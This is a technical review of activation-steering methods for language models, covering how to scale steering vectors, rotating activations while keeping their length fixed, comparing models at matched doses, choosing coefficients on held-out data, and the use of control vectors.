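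Xenos and colleagues steered each model at a single layer, so they did not test their claim about layers. Their results do provide evidence on their claim about models. For the mean difference on TruthfulQA, the best fraction was 0.7 in Llama, 0.6 in Qwen and 0.4 in Gemma, so a fraction tuned in Llama would have been nearly twice the best one in Gemma.

The best fraction varied even more between concepts in the same model and at the same layer. These are the fractions they selected for 50 AxBench concepts in Llama:

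| Vector | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 24 concepts | 20 concepts | 6 concepts |
| Contrastive covariance | 6 concepts | 41 concepts | 3 concepts |

For 16 concepts, the selected fraction for the mean difference was 0.1, the smallest dose above zero. The mean difference may have been unable to steer some of these concepts at any strength, in which case there would be little reason to prefer one fraction over another. Even so, the table suggests that the quality of the direction affects how well a single setting works. With the same scaling rule, the vectors that Xenos and colleagues had cleaned of nuisance differences needed similar fractions for most concepts.

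### Setting the length by its effect

All of these rules measure the displacement inside the model. An experimenter can instead choose the displacement that produces a given effect on the output. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) scales each vector until it raises the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, by 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker similarly compared directions at the same Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral text.

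Scaling each vector to produce the same extra loss takes account of the gain, which none of the rules based on length can do. Suppose the extra loss is roughly ½kδ² for a displacement δ, where k measures how sensitive the model is to the direction. A direction with k = 0.04 reaches an extra loss of 0.5 at a displacement of 5, and one with k = 0.01 reaches it at 10. These two displacements may still produce very different amounts of the trait. The method also requires running the steered model several times for each vector, and the result depends on the texts used to measure the loss.

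In that paper, the scaling also affects which direction the method chooses. The method fits a linear map that predicts how a steering vector changes the sparse-autoencoder features, using examples in which every vector had raised the loss by the same amount. Before fitting the map, it rescales the vectors to length 1 but does not rescale their measured effects. Suppose the two directions above both raise the target feature by 1 per unit of displacement. Their recorded effects are 5 and 10, with the larger belonging to the less disruptive direction, so after rescaling that direction looks twice as effective. The map therefore favours directions that change the target without disturbing much else, even though the fit includes no explicit penalty for side effects.

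## Keeping the length of the activation fixed

Every scaling rule so far sets how much of the unit direction û to add. Whatever the amount, addition changes both the orientation and the length of the activation. If an activation h has length r and cosine c with û, then

‖h + αû‖² = r² + 2αrc + α²

Adding û with a positive coefficient lengthens an activation that points towards û, but can shorten one that points away from it. Several recent methods instead rotate the activation without changing its length.

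### Turning an activation step by step

Any activation lies in a plane with û, so it has the form

h = r(cû + √(1 − c²) q)

where q is a unit vector perpendicular to û. It carries everything in the activation apart from the steering direction, such as topic and grammar. There are several ways to turn h within this plane:

- Renormalised addition adds αû and then multiplies the sum by r/‖h + αû‖, which restores the old length.
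- Rotation by a fixed angle turns every activation the same number of degrees towards û.
- Rotation to a target gives every activation the same final cosine γ with û. The result is r(γû + √(1 − γ²) q).
- Matched addition reaches the same cosine γ by adding a different multiple of û to each token, and leaves the resulting length alone.

Suppose û = (1, 0) and two tokens have activations (7, 24) and (−7, 24). Both have length 25, and their cosines with û are 0.28 and −0.28. Adding 11 to the first gives (18, 24), which has length √(324 + 576) = 30 and cosine 18/30 = 0.6. Multiplying by 25/30 restores the length and gives (15, 20). The activation has turned from 73.7° to 53.1°, or by 20.6°. The same settings affect the second token differently:

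| Operation | First token | Second token | Final cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 24) | (−7, 24) | 0.28 and −0.28 |
| Add 11 | (18, 24) | (4, 24) | 0.60 and 0.16 |
| Add 11, restore the length | (15, 20) | (4.1, 24.7) | 0.60 and 0.16 |
| Rotate by 20.6° | (15, 20) | (1.9, 24.9) | 0.60 and 0.08 |
| Rotate to cosine 0.6 | (15, 20) | (15, 20) | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Matched addition (11 and 25) | (18, 24) | (18, 24) | 0.60 and 0.60 |

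Ordinary addition lengthens the first activation to 30 and shortens the second to 24.3. Rotation to a target makes the two identical here only because the example has two dimensions. In a model, q differs between tokens, so the two activations would have the same cosine with the steering direction but keep their other content. Like the target projection of Stolfo and colleagues, rotation to a target also pulls back activations that are already past the target.

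### Rotation in a fixed plane

In Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen use one plane for all tokens and layers. They compute a mean-difference vector at each layer and take the one most similar to the others as the first axis. The second axis is the first principal component of all these vectors, made perpendicular to the first axis. They rotate the part of each activation that lies in the plane and leave the rest unchanged. The experimenter chooses either how far to rotate or the final angle within the plane.

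This angle is between û and the part of the activation in the plane, not the whole activation. If an activation of length 25 has a part of length 5 in the plane, rotating that part onto û gives a cosine of only 0.2 between the whole activation and û. The same target angle is therefore a larger dose for tokens whose activations have more of their length in the plane.

Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copy of the residual stream that enters each attention and feed-forward block, and leave the stream itself unedited. Steering therefore acts only through the blocks' outputs, with no added vector passing directly along the stream to the final layer.

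Keeping the length fixed did not guarantee coherent text. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation, their models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent, but two with 3 billion often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. They suspect that in small models other features share the plane of rotation. Rotating only the activations with a positive projection on û made the text more stable.

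Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, give a different explanation, that the formula for rotating to a target position changes the activation's length. With h_P as the part inside the plane and b₁ and b₂ as its perpendicular unit axes, the formula is

y = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Their proof sets θ to 0, shows that y usually differs from h, and wrongly concludes that its length must differ too. Here θ is a final position, so setting it to 0 moves the inside part onto the first axis. In the example, (7, 24) becomes (25, 0), which still has length 25. In general, the formula replaces h_P with a vector of equal length in the same plane. The remainder is perpendicular to both, so the total length stays the same. Dang and Ngo correctly prove that their own formula, which rotates by a chosen amount, also preserves length.

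### Do activations lie on a sphere?

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) argues that adding a steering vector inevitably changes an activation's length, which may damage the model's representations and its open-ended text. The case for rotating the activation instead assumes that the activations at a layer lie close to a sphere, so changing an activation's length takes it outside its normal range. It also assumes that length carries no information about the concept, so steering does not need to change it.

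*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the first premise. In a vector with many independent entries of similar size, large and small entries average out, so the length varies little. For D normally distributed entries, the length's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is about 1/√(2D), or 1.1% when D is 4,096. Massive activations break the assumption of similar sizes. The paper also argues that normalisation layers constrain the stream's length, but in most models these layers rescale only the copy that each block reads.

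Measured variation is larger than 1.1%. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients between 2.5% and 7.3% in four models, and treats the activations as lying on a sphere. In a blog post about their own measurements, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) conclude that the evidence does not support the claim that activations lie on a sphere. The table gives some of the coefficients they measured three quarters of the way through each model. The first two columns are for the last token of the prompt.

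| Model | TruthfulQA | Range over ten datasets | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.0% | 5–13% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 7.3% | 5–9% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.9% | 5–13% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without chat training | 8.2% | 5–15% | 89.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 51.5% | 17–88% | 21.1% |

The two papers hardly disagree where they overlap. Dalili and colleagues measured activations at the last token on TruthfulQA, in models that included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the first two rows of the table fall within the range they report. Activation lengths in Llama vary about twice as much on news articles and web text as on TruthfulQA, which consists of short questions in one format. The variation also depends on the layer. Aparin and Gaintseva report low variation in Llama and Qwen only at the final layer and typically 10–15% at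 intermediate ones, while Dalili and colleagues summarise all the layers of a model in one figure. Neither paper gives a threshold above which the lengths vary too much for the activations to be treated as lying on a sphere.

Gemma is a clear exception, and Dalili and colleagues' four models did not include it. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, as well as each block's input. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that this causes the large variation in activation length, but they did not test the idea or explain how it would work. Normalising the output could cause variation if a few of the learned weights applied afterwards are very large, because the output's length would then depend on how much of it falls on those entries. Otherwise, normalising should make the output's length more uniform.

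Length-preserving steering doesn't strictly require activations to lie on a sphere, because it restores each token's activation to its original length. The assumption matters more for methods like that of Dalili and colleagues, which uses only angles to judge how close an activation is to the training examples.

### Does length carry the concept?

To test the second premise, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers on three versions of the same activations: the originals, the originals rescaled to length 1, and the lengths alone. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, which covered truthfulness, toxicity and two kinds of sentiment text. In all 28 combinations, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Classifiers trained only on the lengths scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, accuracy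 for truthfulness was 81.6% with the originals, 81.1% with the rescaled activations and 53.8% with the lengths alone. The result also held in Gemma, despite the varied lengths of its activations.

This supports the premise for these concepts, though a linear classifier given only the length can detect little more than whether one class has longer activations. It also doesn't show that steering must keep the length fixed. If length carries no information about the concept, changing it shouldn't alter the concept, so the reason to preserve it has to be its effect on the quality of the text.

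### The controlled experiment

Aparin and Gaintseva compared the methods using the same mean-difference direction, computed from 256 pairs, at the same layer of each model. They set target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For the methods that apply a fixed displacement or angle, they searched for the setting that gave the same average cosine. They measured the intended effect, accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, and perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, which measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text.

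Restoring the activation's old length after matched addition gives exactly the same result as rotation to a target, which Aparin and Gaintseva call Spherical Steering. Adding a multiple of û doesn't change the part of the activation along q, so the sum stays in the same plane and on the same side of û. Only one ray there has cosine γ, and matched addition and rotation both end on it. In the example, restoring the length turns (18, 24) into (15, 20).

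The two methods therefore differ only in the length of the activation they produce. For an activation that starts perpendicular to û, matched addition multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at a target of γ = 0.3 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. At low targets, the methods gave similar results on every measure. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity much more than matched addition did and lowered MMLU accuracy, while the intended effect was about the same on average.

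Restoring the length mattered much less when every token received the same displacement. In the paper, ordinary and renormalised addition had similar effects and similar perplexity, though the blog post reports that renormalising worsens the text. The effect of restoring the length therefore seems to depend on whether the displacement varies between tokens.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Renormalised addition and rotation by a fixed angle both preserve length, but rotation raised perplexity far more at high average cosines. Adding a fixed displacement turns long activations less than short ones, whereas rotation turns them all by the same angle. The very long activations at the first token have a special role in attention, so turning them sharply could do unusual damage. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to how the turning varies between tokens, but they did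 not test whether the first token is responsible.

Rotation to a target, which gives every token exactly the same cosine, achieved the highest scores for the intended effect, even at a target of 0.5. But its perplexity was high at stronger targets, so an intervention that controls the cosine precisely can still damage the text.

### Changing the length at a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated each activation to its target and multiplied the result by a factor β between 0.9 and 1.2. This changes the length without changing the orientation. Perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the effect is the change in the task score in percentage points:

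| Target cosine | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Effect, β = 1 | Effect, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 84 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, lengthening the activation by 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the longest setting was the best in all 70 runs. Strong steering is therefore more stable when the activation is lengthened than when its length is kept fixed. The practical gain is small, though, because a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged. At a target of 0.3, steering already achieved most of the available effect, and the length made almost no difference.

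Length matters even though the next block normalises its input, because the block's output is added to the unnormalised stream. If the stream is 20% longer, the same output changes its direction less, as if the output were only 83% as large. A longer stream may therefore help by weakening the effect of later blocks' reactions to an unusual input.

Aparin and Gaintseva propose instead that an activation's length limits how much content it can hold, so strong steering at a fixed length leaves less room for the rest. In the example, rotation shrinks the second entry from 24 to 20, while matched addition leaves it at 24. However, multiplying by β enlarges the steered part and the rest by the same factor, so it can't change their ratio within the activation. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

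Even angle and length together do not fully describe an intervention. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed and turned the remaining content, q, towards another direction. A turn of 0.2 radians, about 11°, raised perplexity by 22–23%, and by more when activations normally vary a lot in the new direction. A rotation in a fixed plane, as in Angular Steering, can disturb q in this way because it also changes the activation's component along the plane's second axis.

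### Rotation against addition in practice

Spherical Steering, by You and colleagues, also has a gate, which Aparin and Gaintseva's version omits. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), the method compares how well an activation matches û and −û, and rotates it only if it matches −û sufficiently better. The gate can react sharply to small differences. Dalili and colleagues use the same scores to multiply their steering strength by 1/(1 + exp(2κc)), where c is the activation's cosine with û and κ is usually 20. With κ = 20, the multiplier is 0.98 at a cosine of −0.1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.02 at 0.1.

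When rotation is gated, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the rotation or the gate. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison of directions using gated rotation, with side effects matched on neutral text. The gate responded differently to the task texts, so some directions received a larger intervention on the task than the mean difference did. They did not run an ungated version. Wherever they could make the comparison, though, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were, so that finding does not depend on using addition.

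Dalili and colleagues also tested gated Spherical Steering against Contrastive Activation Addition. The truthfulness score is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. The perplexity comes from a separate experiment on reducing toxicity.

| Model | Truthfulness, addition | Truthfulness, rotation | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, addition | Perplexity, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
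| Falcon 7B | 37.9 | 37.7 | 15.4 | 75.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 60.8 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.7 | 61.4 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 |

Neither method is consistently better. In Falcon, addition damaged the text more but also reduced toxicity further, so the difference may only reflect a larger dose. In Qwen, the two methods reduced toxicity by similar amounts, but rotation raised perplexity much more.

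Other results favour rotation. Dalili and colleagues' own method moves each activation along the sphere towards examples of the desired behaviour, and it performed worse in Llama when they replaced the spherical geometry with flat geometry. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that its spherical update defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. Both methods are more elaborate than a single mean difference, so these results do not contradict Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison.

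### An angle as the unit of dose

An angle is a better unit of dose than a raw coefficient because it accounts for each activation's length. A target cosine also accounts for where the activation starts. When Aparin and Gaintseva calibrated their methods, the coefficient needed for a given average cosine depended heavily on the model, and they had to search a much wider range for Gemma. The angle needed was less sensitive to the scale of the stream.

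Measuring the dose as an angle has a smaller advantage over a per-token relative dose. If an activation is perpendicular to û, a relative dose of 0.2 always turns it by 11.3°, so either unit determines the other. If activations start out partly aligned with û or against it, the same relative dose can turn them by different angles.

The same angle can still have different effects in different models. At a target cosine of 0.5, rotation multiplied perplexity by 19 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with an average of 8 across all seven models. The experiment used only one depth per model, so it did not test whether a given angle has the same effect at different layers. Setting the angle also cannot correct for prompts on which the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, as it did on some of Tan and colleagues' questions.

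## Comparing models and choosing a coefficient

The dose can be measured as a length, an angle or a fraction of the stream's length, but none of these units determines how large it should be. Comparing models requires choosing a dose for each, and careless choices can produce a trend that looks like a property of the models.

### How a trend with model size appeared and disappeared

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen asked whether larger models are easier to steer. For a concept such as Paris, they averaged the activations over a few sentences about the city and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. In their first pipeline, they added this raw vector at a fixed layer, with the same coefficient in every model, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew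 with every increase in size, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale.

At coefficient 1, the models received unequal doses: the added vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation. The dose had no clear relation to model size, so unequal doses alone can't easily explain an effect that rose with every step up in size. (According to the methods section, activations grow longer with model size, but the measured lengths go up and down.)

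The outcome measure was also too easy to satisfy, because a vector that makes all city names more likely raises the probability of "Paris" without representing Paris in particular. The researchers therefore switched to measuring the contrast with a control concept. If steering raises the log-probability of words for Paris by 3 and of words for Tokyo by 2.5, the contrast is only 0.5.

Layer and strength also mattered. The researchers first tried a relative dose of 1 at two thirds of each model's depth. They counted a concept as passing if its vector raised the contrast, the control's vector lowered it, and random vectors did neither. The pass rates were erratic, and one could have read them as a collapse in larger models.

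They then chose the layer and strength separately for each model. They split 24 concepts into four groups, searched three depths and five relative doses on three of the groups, and scored the best combination on the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been held out once.

| Parameters, billions | Pass rate, same layer and dose for all | Pass rate, chosen on other concepts | Average contrast, chosen on other concepts |
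|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

With this procedure, steering worked at every size, and the contrast rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). The largest model is about 4.5 doublings above the smallest, so the total rise would be 1.4 on an average of 12, or 3.3 at the upper end of the interval. The researchers therefore claim only that they detected no trend. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

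Even that interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size in general. It comes from resampling concepts while keeping the same five models, so it leaves out the variation between separate training runs. That variation may be large, since the average contrast falls from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbouring models. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. With only five models and this much scatter, we can predict very little about a sixth.

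### Which correction removed the trend

To find the cause of the original trend, the researchers tested raw and relative doses, each with a fixed layer and strength and with a layer and strength chosen on held-out concepts. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) with raw doses at the fixed setting, and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) with relative doses at the chosen setting. The researchers attribute the much wider second interval to using three test prompts per concept instead of six.

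The trend was no longer significant even with raw doses, so units alone do not explain it. All four combinations used the contrast as the outcome measure, and that change seems to have been enough to remove the trend. The researchers conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes it. Their experiment doesn't establish this for dose or layer, because they never tested the original outcome measure with a corrected dose or a corrected layer. The interval for raw doses only just includes zero, so a weak trend may have survived.

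The contrast doesn't measure whether the model can still write fluently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Paris vector at a relative dose of 0.2 turned a short story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent. At 0.35, the model repeated "Parisian" over and over. The main search started at 0.25, so some of the strengths it selected may be useless for generating text.

### An earlier report that steering weakens with size

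Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reached the opposite conclusion from the first Qwen3 pipeline. They steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusal, one layer at a time, using multiple-choice questions. The largest effect at any layer shrank as the models grew, and they fitted the curve

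y = 0.081 + 2.4 exp(−0.42x)

where y is the largest effect and x the number of parameters in billions.

The curve gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so almost all of the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A formula with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and level off, so the good fit is not evidence of an exponential law. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 1.66, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

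Ali and colleagues rescaled their vectors to the average length of the difference vectors rather than to a fraction of the stream's length, and they report no sweep of coefficients. The dose relative to the stream's length may therefore have been smaller in the larger models. They suspect that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it, and they leave testing stronger vectors to future work. Without that test, we can't tell from their data whether a model was less steerable or the dose was too small.

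A ceiling effect may also have contributed. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. Their explanation is that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models started closer to that maximum, the same change in log-odds would have produced a smaller change in probability.

The researchers use the audit's results for models above 14 billion parameters only as evidence that steering still works at that size. The average contrast was lower in these models. It was 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B but 4.5 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and 13.1 in Qwen3 14B but 4.9 in Qwen3 32B. But the researchers searched only two depths and three strengths in the larger models, and the lowest relative dose was 0.5 instead of 0.25. A model that responds best to small doses would look less steerable for that reason alone.

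### Choosing on one set of questions and testing on another

Choosing the layer and coefficient separately for each model avoids the problems of a shared setting, but picking the best score tends to exaggerate the improvement. For example, nine layers and nine coefficients give 81 combinations. If every combination truly improves the score by 0.10, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the 81 measured improvements will be about 0.17. The exaggeration is usually smaller in a real search, because all combinations are tested on the same questions and their errors are therefore correlated.

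The remedy is to measure the chosen setting again on questions that played no part in the choice:

1. Split the questions into three sets, one for computing the vector, one for choosing the setting and one for the final test.
2. Scan layers and coefficients on the second set.
3. Fix one layer and one coefficient.
4. Test that setting once on the third set, and keep the result even if it is disappointing.

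Each behaviour needs its own coefficient search. Bas and Novak found that personas and formatting styles reached the highest trait scores, at modest coefficients, while scores for personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier as the coefficient increased.

The search also needs a limit on side effects, or it will select whichever coefficient distorts the model most in the desired direction. Raj set such limits for each behaviour and model he studied. For sycophancy, he used 900 questions to compute the vector, 300 to choose the setting and 300 to test it.

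Raj first tried every layer at coefficients −1 and 1. He then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. After choosing the layer, he measured capabilities with three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). For each coefficient, he computed the lower end of a 95% interval for the change in accuracy on each test. A coefficient was acceptable at a budget of 3 points if none of the three lower ends was below −3. He picked the acceptable coefficient with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if no other coefficient qualified.

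Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 choices at each budget. A non-zero choice was confirmed if, on new questions, its behavioural gain was clearly above zero and it again met the limit on all three tests.

| Loss budget, percentage points | Non-zero choices, out of 56 | Kept the behavioural gain | Kept within the budget | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
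| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 48–56* | 43–56* | 43 (76.8%) |

The starred ranges are estimates, because Raj gives only the joint figure for the 5-point budget. At least 43 choices must have met each condition. The figure of 48 is based on the assumption that every choice that kept its gain at 3 points also kept it at 5.

Across the 109 distinct non-zero settings, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose them and 0.124 on new questions, so the search had barely inflated the gains. Most failures at the 1-point budget came from the capability tests.

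Some of those failures may be due to sampling noise. Suppose steering changes 60 answers out of 1,500, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is about 0.5 points, so the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about −1 point. A harmless vector then passes or fails a 1-point budget largely by luck, and one that passes the first test will often fail a second. Raj also warns that the strict budget is sensitive to sample size.

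### Losses outside the chosen tests

A capability budget limits losses only in the capabilities the experimenter measures. Raj tested the settings chosen under a 3-point budget on GSM8K, school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, though individual results were noisy because each setting was tested on only 64 problems. The decline was clear in 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, with larger increases at larger relative doses (a rank correlation of 0.82).

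The behavioural gains did not always carry over to free-form text either. A language model scored answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, without knowing which answers came from steered models:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the same settings had worked on multiple-choice questions. Raj did not check the scores against human ratings, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

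### What control vectors rule out

A steered model may change its answers simply because adding a vector disturbed it. To test this, experimenters repeat the measurement with other vectors as controls. Raj used three kinds of control vector, with 20 of each kind for each of the 109 settings. The last column shows the number of settings where the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

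| Control vector | Explanation it tests | Settings where the real vector did better |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | Any push of this size would do | 105 |
| Random direction, same shift in unrelated outputs | Any equally disruptive push would do | 92 |
| Same pairs with labels shuffled, same length | The texts and the averaging would do, whatever the labels | 79 |

The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, and all three kinds of control averaged less than 0.004. With 20 control vectors per setting, the percentile is close to the best single control, so Raj treats the counts as descriptive.

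The second control deals with a weakness of the first, since vectors of equal length can disturb the model unequally. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by their Kullback–Leibler divergence on neutral prompts, as Sadeghi and Becker did. For a small coefficient c and a vector v, the divergence is about

½c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction. Equal lengths leave vᵀFv free to vary, while equal divergences fix the whole expression. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts and number of tokens.

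The third control is hard to interpret because a vector made from shuffled labels often still contains some of the trait. To shuffle the labels, the experimenter flips the sign of each pair's difference at random and then averages the differences. Suppose 100 differences each have length 8 and a component of 4 along the real vector. After random flips, the components mostly cancel, and their average is typically about 0.4 in either direction. But the length of the whole averaged vector also shrinks, to about 0.8. The shuffled vector therefore has a typical cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with the real one, and rescaling it to full length restores a large push toward or away from the trait. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the component and the total length shrink at the same rate.

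Luo and colleagues derive this in general. The standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = (root mean square of the components along the mean difference) / (root mean square of the lengths)

The more closely the pairs agree, the more the shuffled control resembles the vector it is meant to test. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. This resemblance also explains how Raj's shuffled vectors could average almost zero and still rival the real vector at 30 settings. Some pointed towards the trait and others away from it, so they cancelled in the average.

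### How specific is a steering effect?

Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions, 320 directions from the eight leading principal components of the activations, and 320 shuffled vectors, all at nearly the same divergence. The real vector shifted the logits towards the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average. None of the random or principal-component vectors matched it, but four shuffled ones did, all with a cosine above 0.8. That gives a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, which is above the limit of 0.01 they had set in advance.

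They also grouped all 960 control vectors by their cosine with the real one:

| Average cosine with the real vector | Effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The sign of the direction matters, so the effect isn't just general disruption. But a vector with a cosine of only 0.3 with the real one produced almost three quarters of the effect. Beating random directions therefore shows only that the real vector works better than nearly perpendicular ones. It doesn't show that no other direction works, or even that the real vector is much better than directions close to it. The groups mix different kinds of control, so the cosine may not explain the whole pattern.

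Purely random directions averaged 27% of the real effect, whereas Raj's random directions averaged almost none. Raj averaged over steering in both directions, so a disturbance that always pushes answers the same way would largely cancel out. It would not cancel in an experiment that steers in only one direction, so such an experiment needs the random baseline more.

None of these controls detects a nuisance difference that consistently accompanies the trait, because shuffling the labels scrambles both. Detecting it requires a test in which the trait and the nuisance would produce different results. For example, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy might just make the model contradict people. To check for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods.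 Steering improved the answers to mistaken users in all four cases, but in three of them it also made the answers to correct users worse, which looks more like a general tendency to disagree than a commitment to the truth.

The choice of score affected other conclusions too. On a new set of 1,024 claims, the Qwen vector still shifted the logits in the intended direction, but accuracy did not measurably improve in any of the three models tested.

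A vector that fails a strict comparison may still work, because the test may be too weak to detect its effect. Luo and colleagues recommend checking this by running the test on artificial vectors whose cosine with the real one is known, and finding the smallest cosine at which it detects an effect. Their vectors for switching from English to French passed the full set of comparisons in both models they tried, so the requirements can be met.

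### Narrowing the search

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step search for the coefficient, which they say their theory suggests. The experimenter first finds the largest coefficient that can be used before the model clearly breaks down, for instance because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output no longer depends on the prompt. Within that range, the experimenter picks the coefficient that gives the strongest expression of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a limit. Raj's procedure resembles the second step but uses test accuracy instead of cross-entropy, and his results give some idea of how well such a limit holds on new data.

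Near zero, the extra loss grows with the square of the coefficient, so one measurement at a small coefficient can suggest which value to try for a given loss limit. If the extra loss is 0.01 at coefficient 0.5, a limit of 0.1 suggests trying a coefficient near 1.6. The experimenter still has to measure the loss there, because the rule holds only for small coefficients. The rule also can't be used to predict the trait, and Luo and colleagues warn against using the similar rule for divergence to extrapolate behaviour.

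### Strengths that depend on the prompt

A single coefficient is a compromise if prompts respond differently to it, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing one for each prompt. They cite 2025 methods by Hedström and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues that do this. Bas and Novak cite another, Adaptive Activation Steering, which adjusts the steering strength for each input and improved results on truthfulness tasks.

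The target projection of Stolfo and colleagues and the cosine-based multiplier of Dalili and colleagues vary the strength from token to token, so no single coefficient describes the dose. A reader needs to know the rule that sets the strength and the distribution of displacements it produced, because two prompts may have received very different doses.

### Strengths learned in training

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the coefficient α together with the steering vector v. They use gradient descent on example answers that contain a concept, instead of subtracting means. Earlier methods of this kind trained only the direction, then searched for a coefficient separately for each concept.

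α and v are hard to train together because they affect the model only through their product, so one can do nearly all the learning while the other hardly changes. For a stream with n entries, they start v with random entries of typical size 1/√n and α at a constant times √n. According to their analysis, the learning rate should also be proportional to √n for α and to 1/√n for v. With 1,600 entries, v starts with a length of about 1 and α at 40 times the constant. If the stream's entries have a typical size of 1, the stream's length is also about 40, so the constant is the initial relative dose. The scaling therefore keeps the initial relative dose the same in wider models, although training can change the dose.

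Bao and colleagues tested the method on AxBench, which scores concept, relevance and fluency together from 0 to 2. These are the results with the standard language-modelling objective, alongside some baselines:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, coefficient chosen afterwards | 0.30 | 0.32 | – |
| Vector trained at coefficient 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | – |
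| Vector trained at varying coefficients, final one chosen afterwards | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
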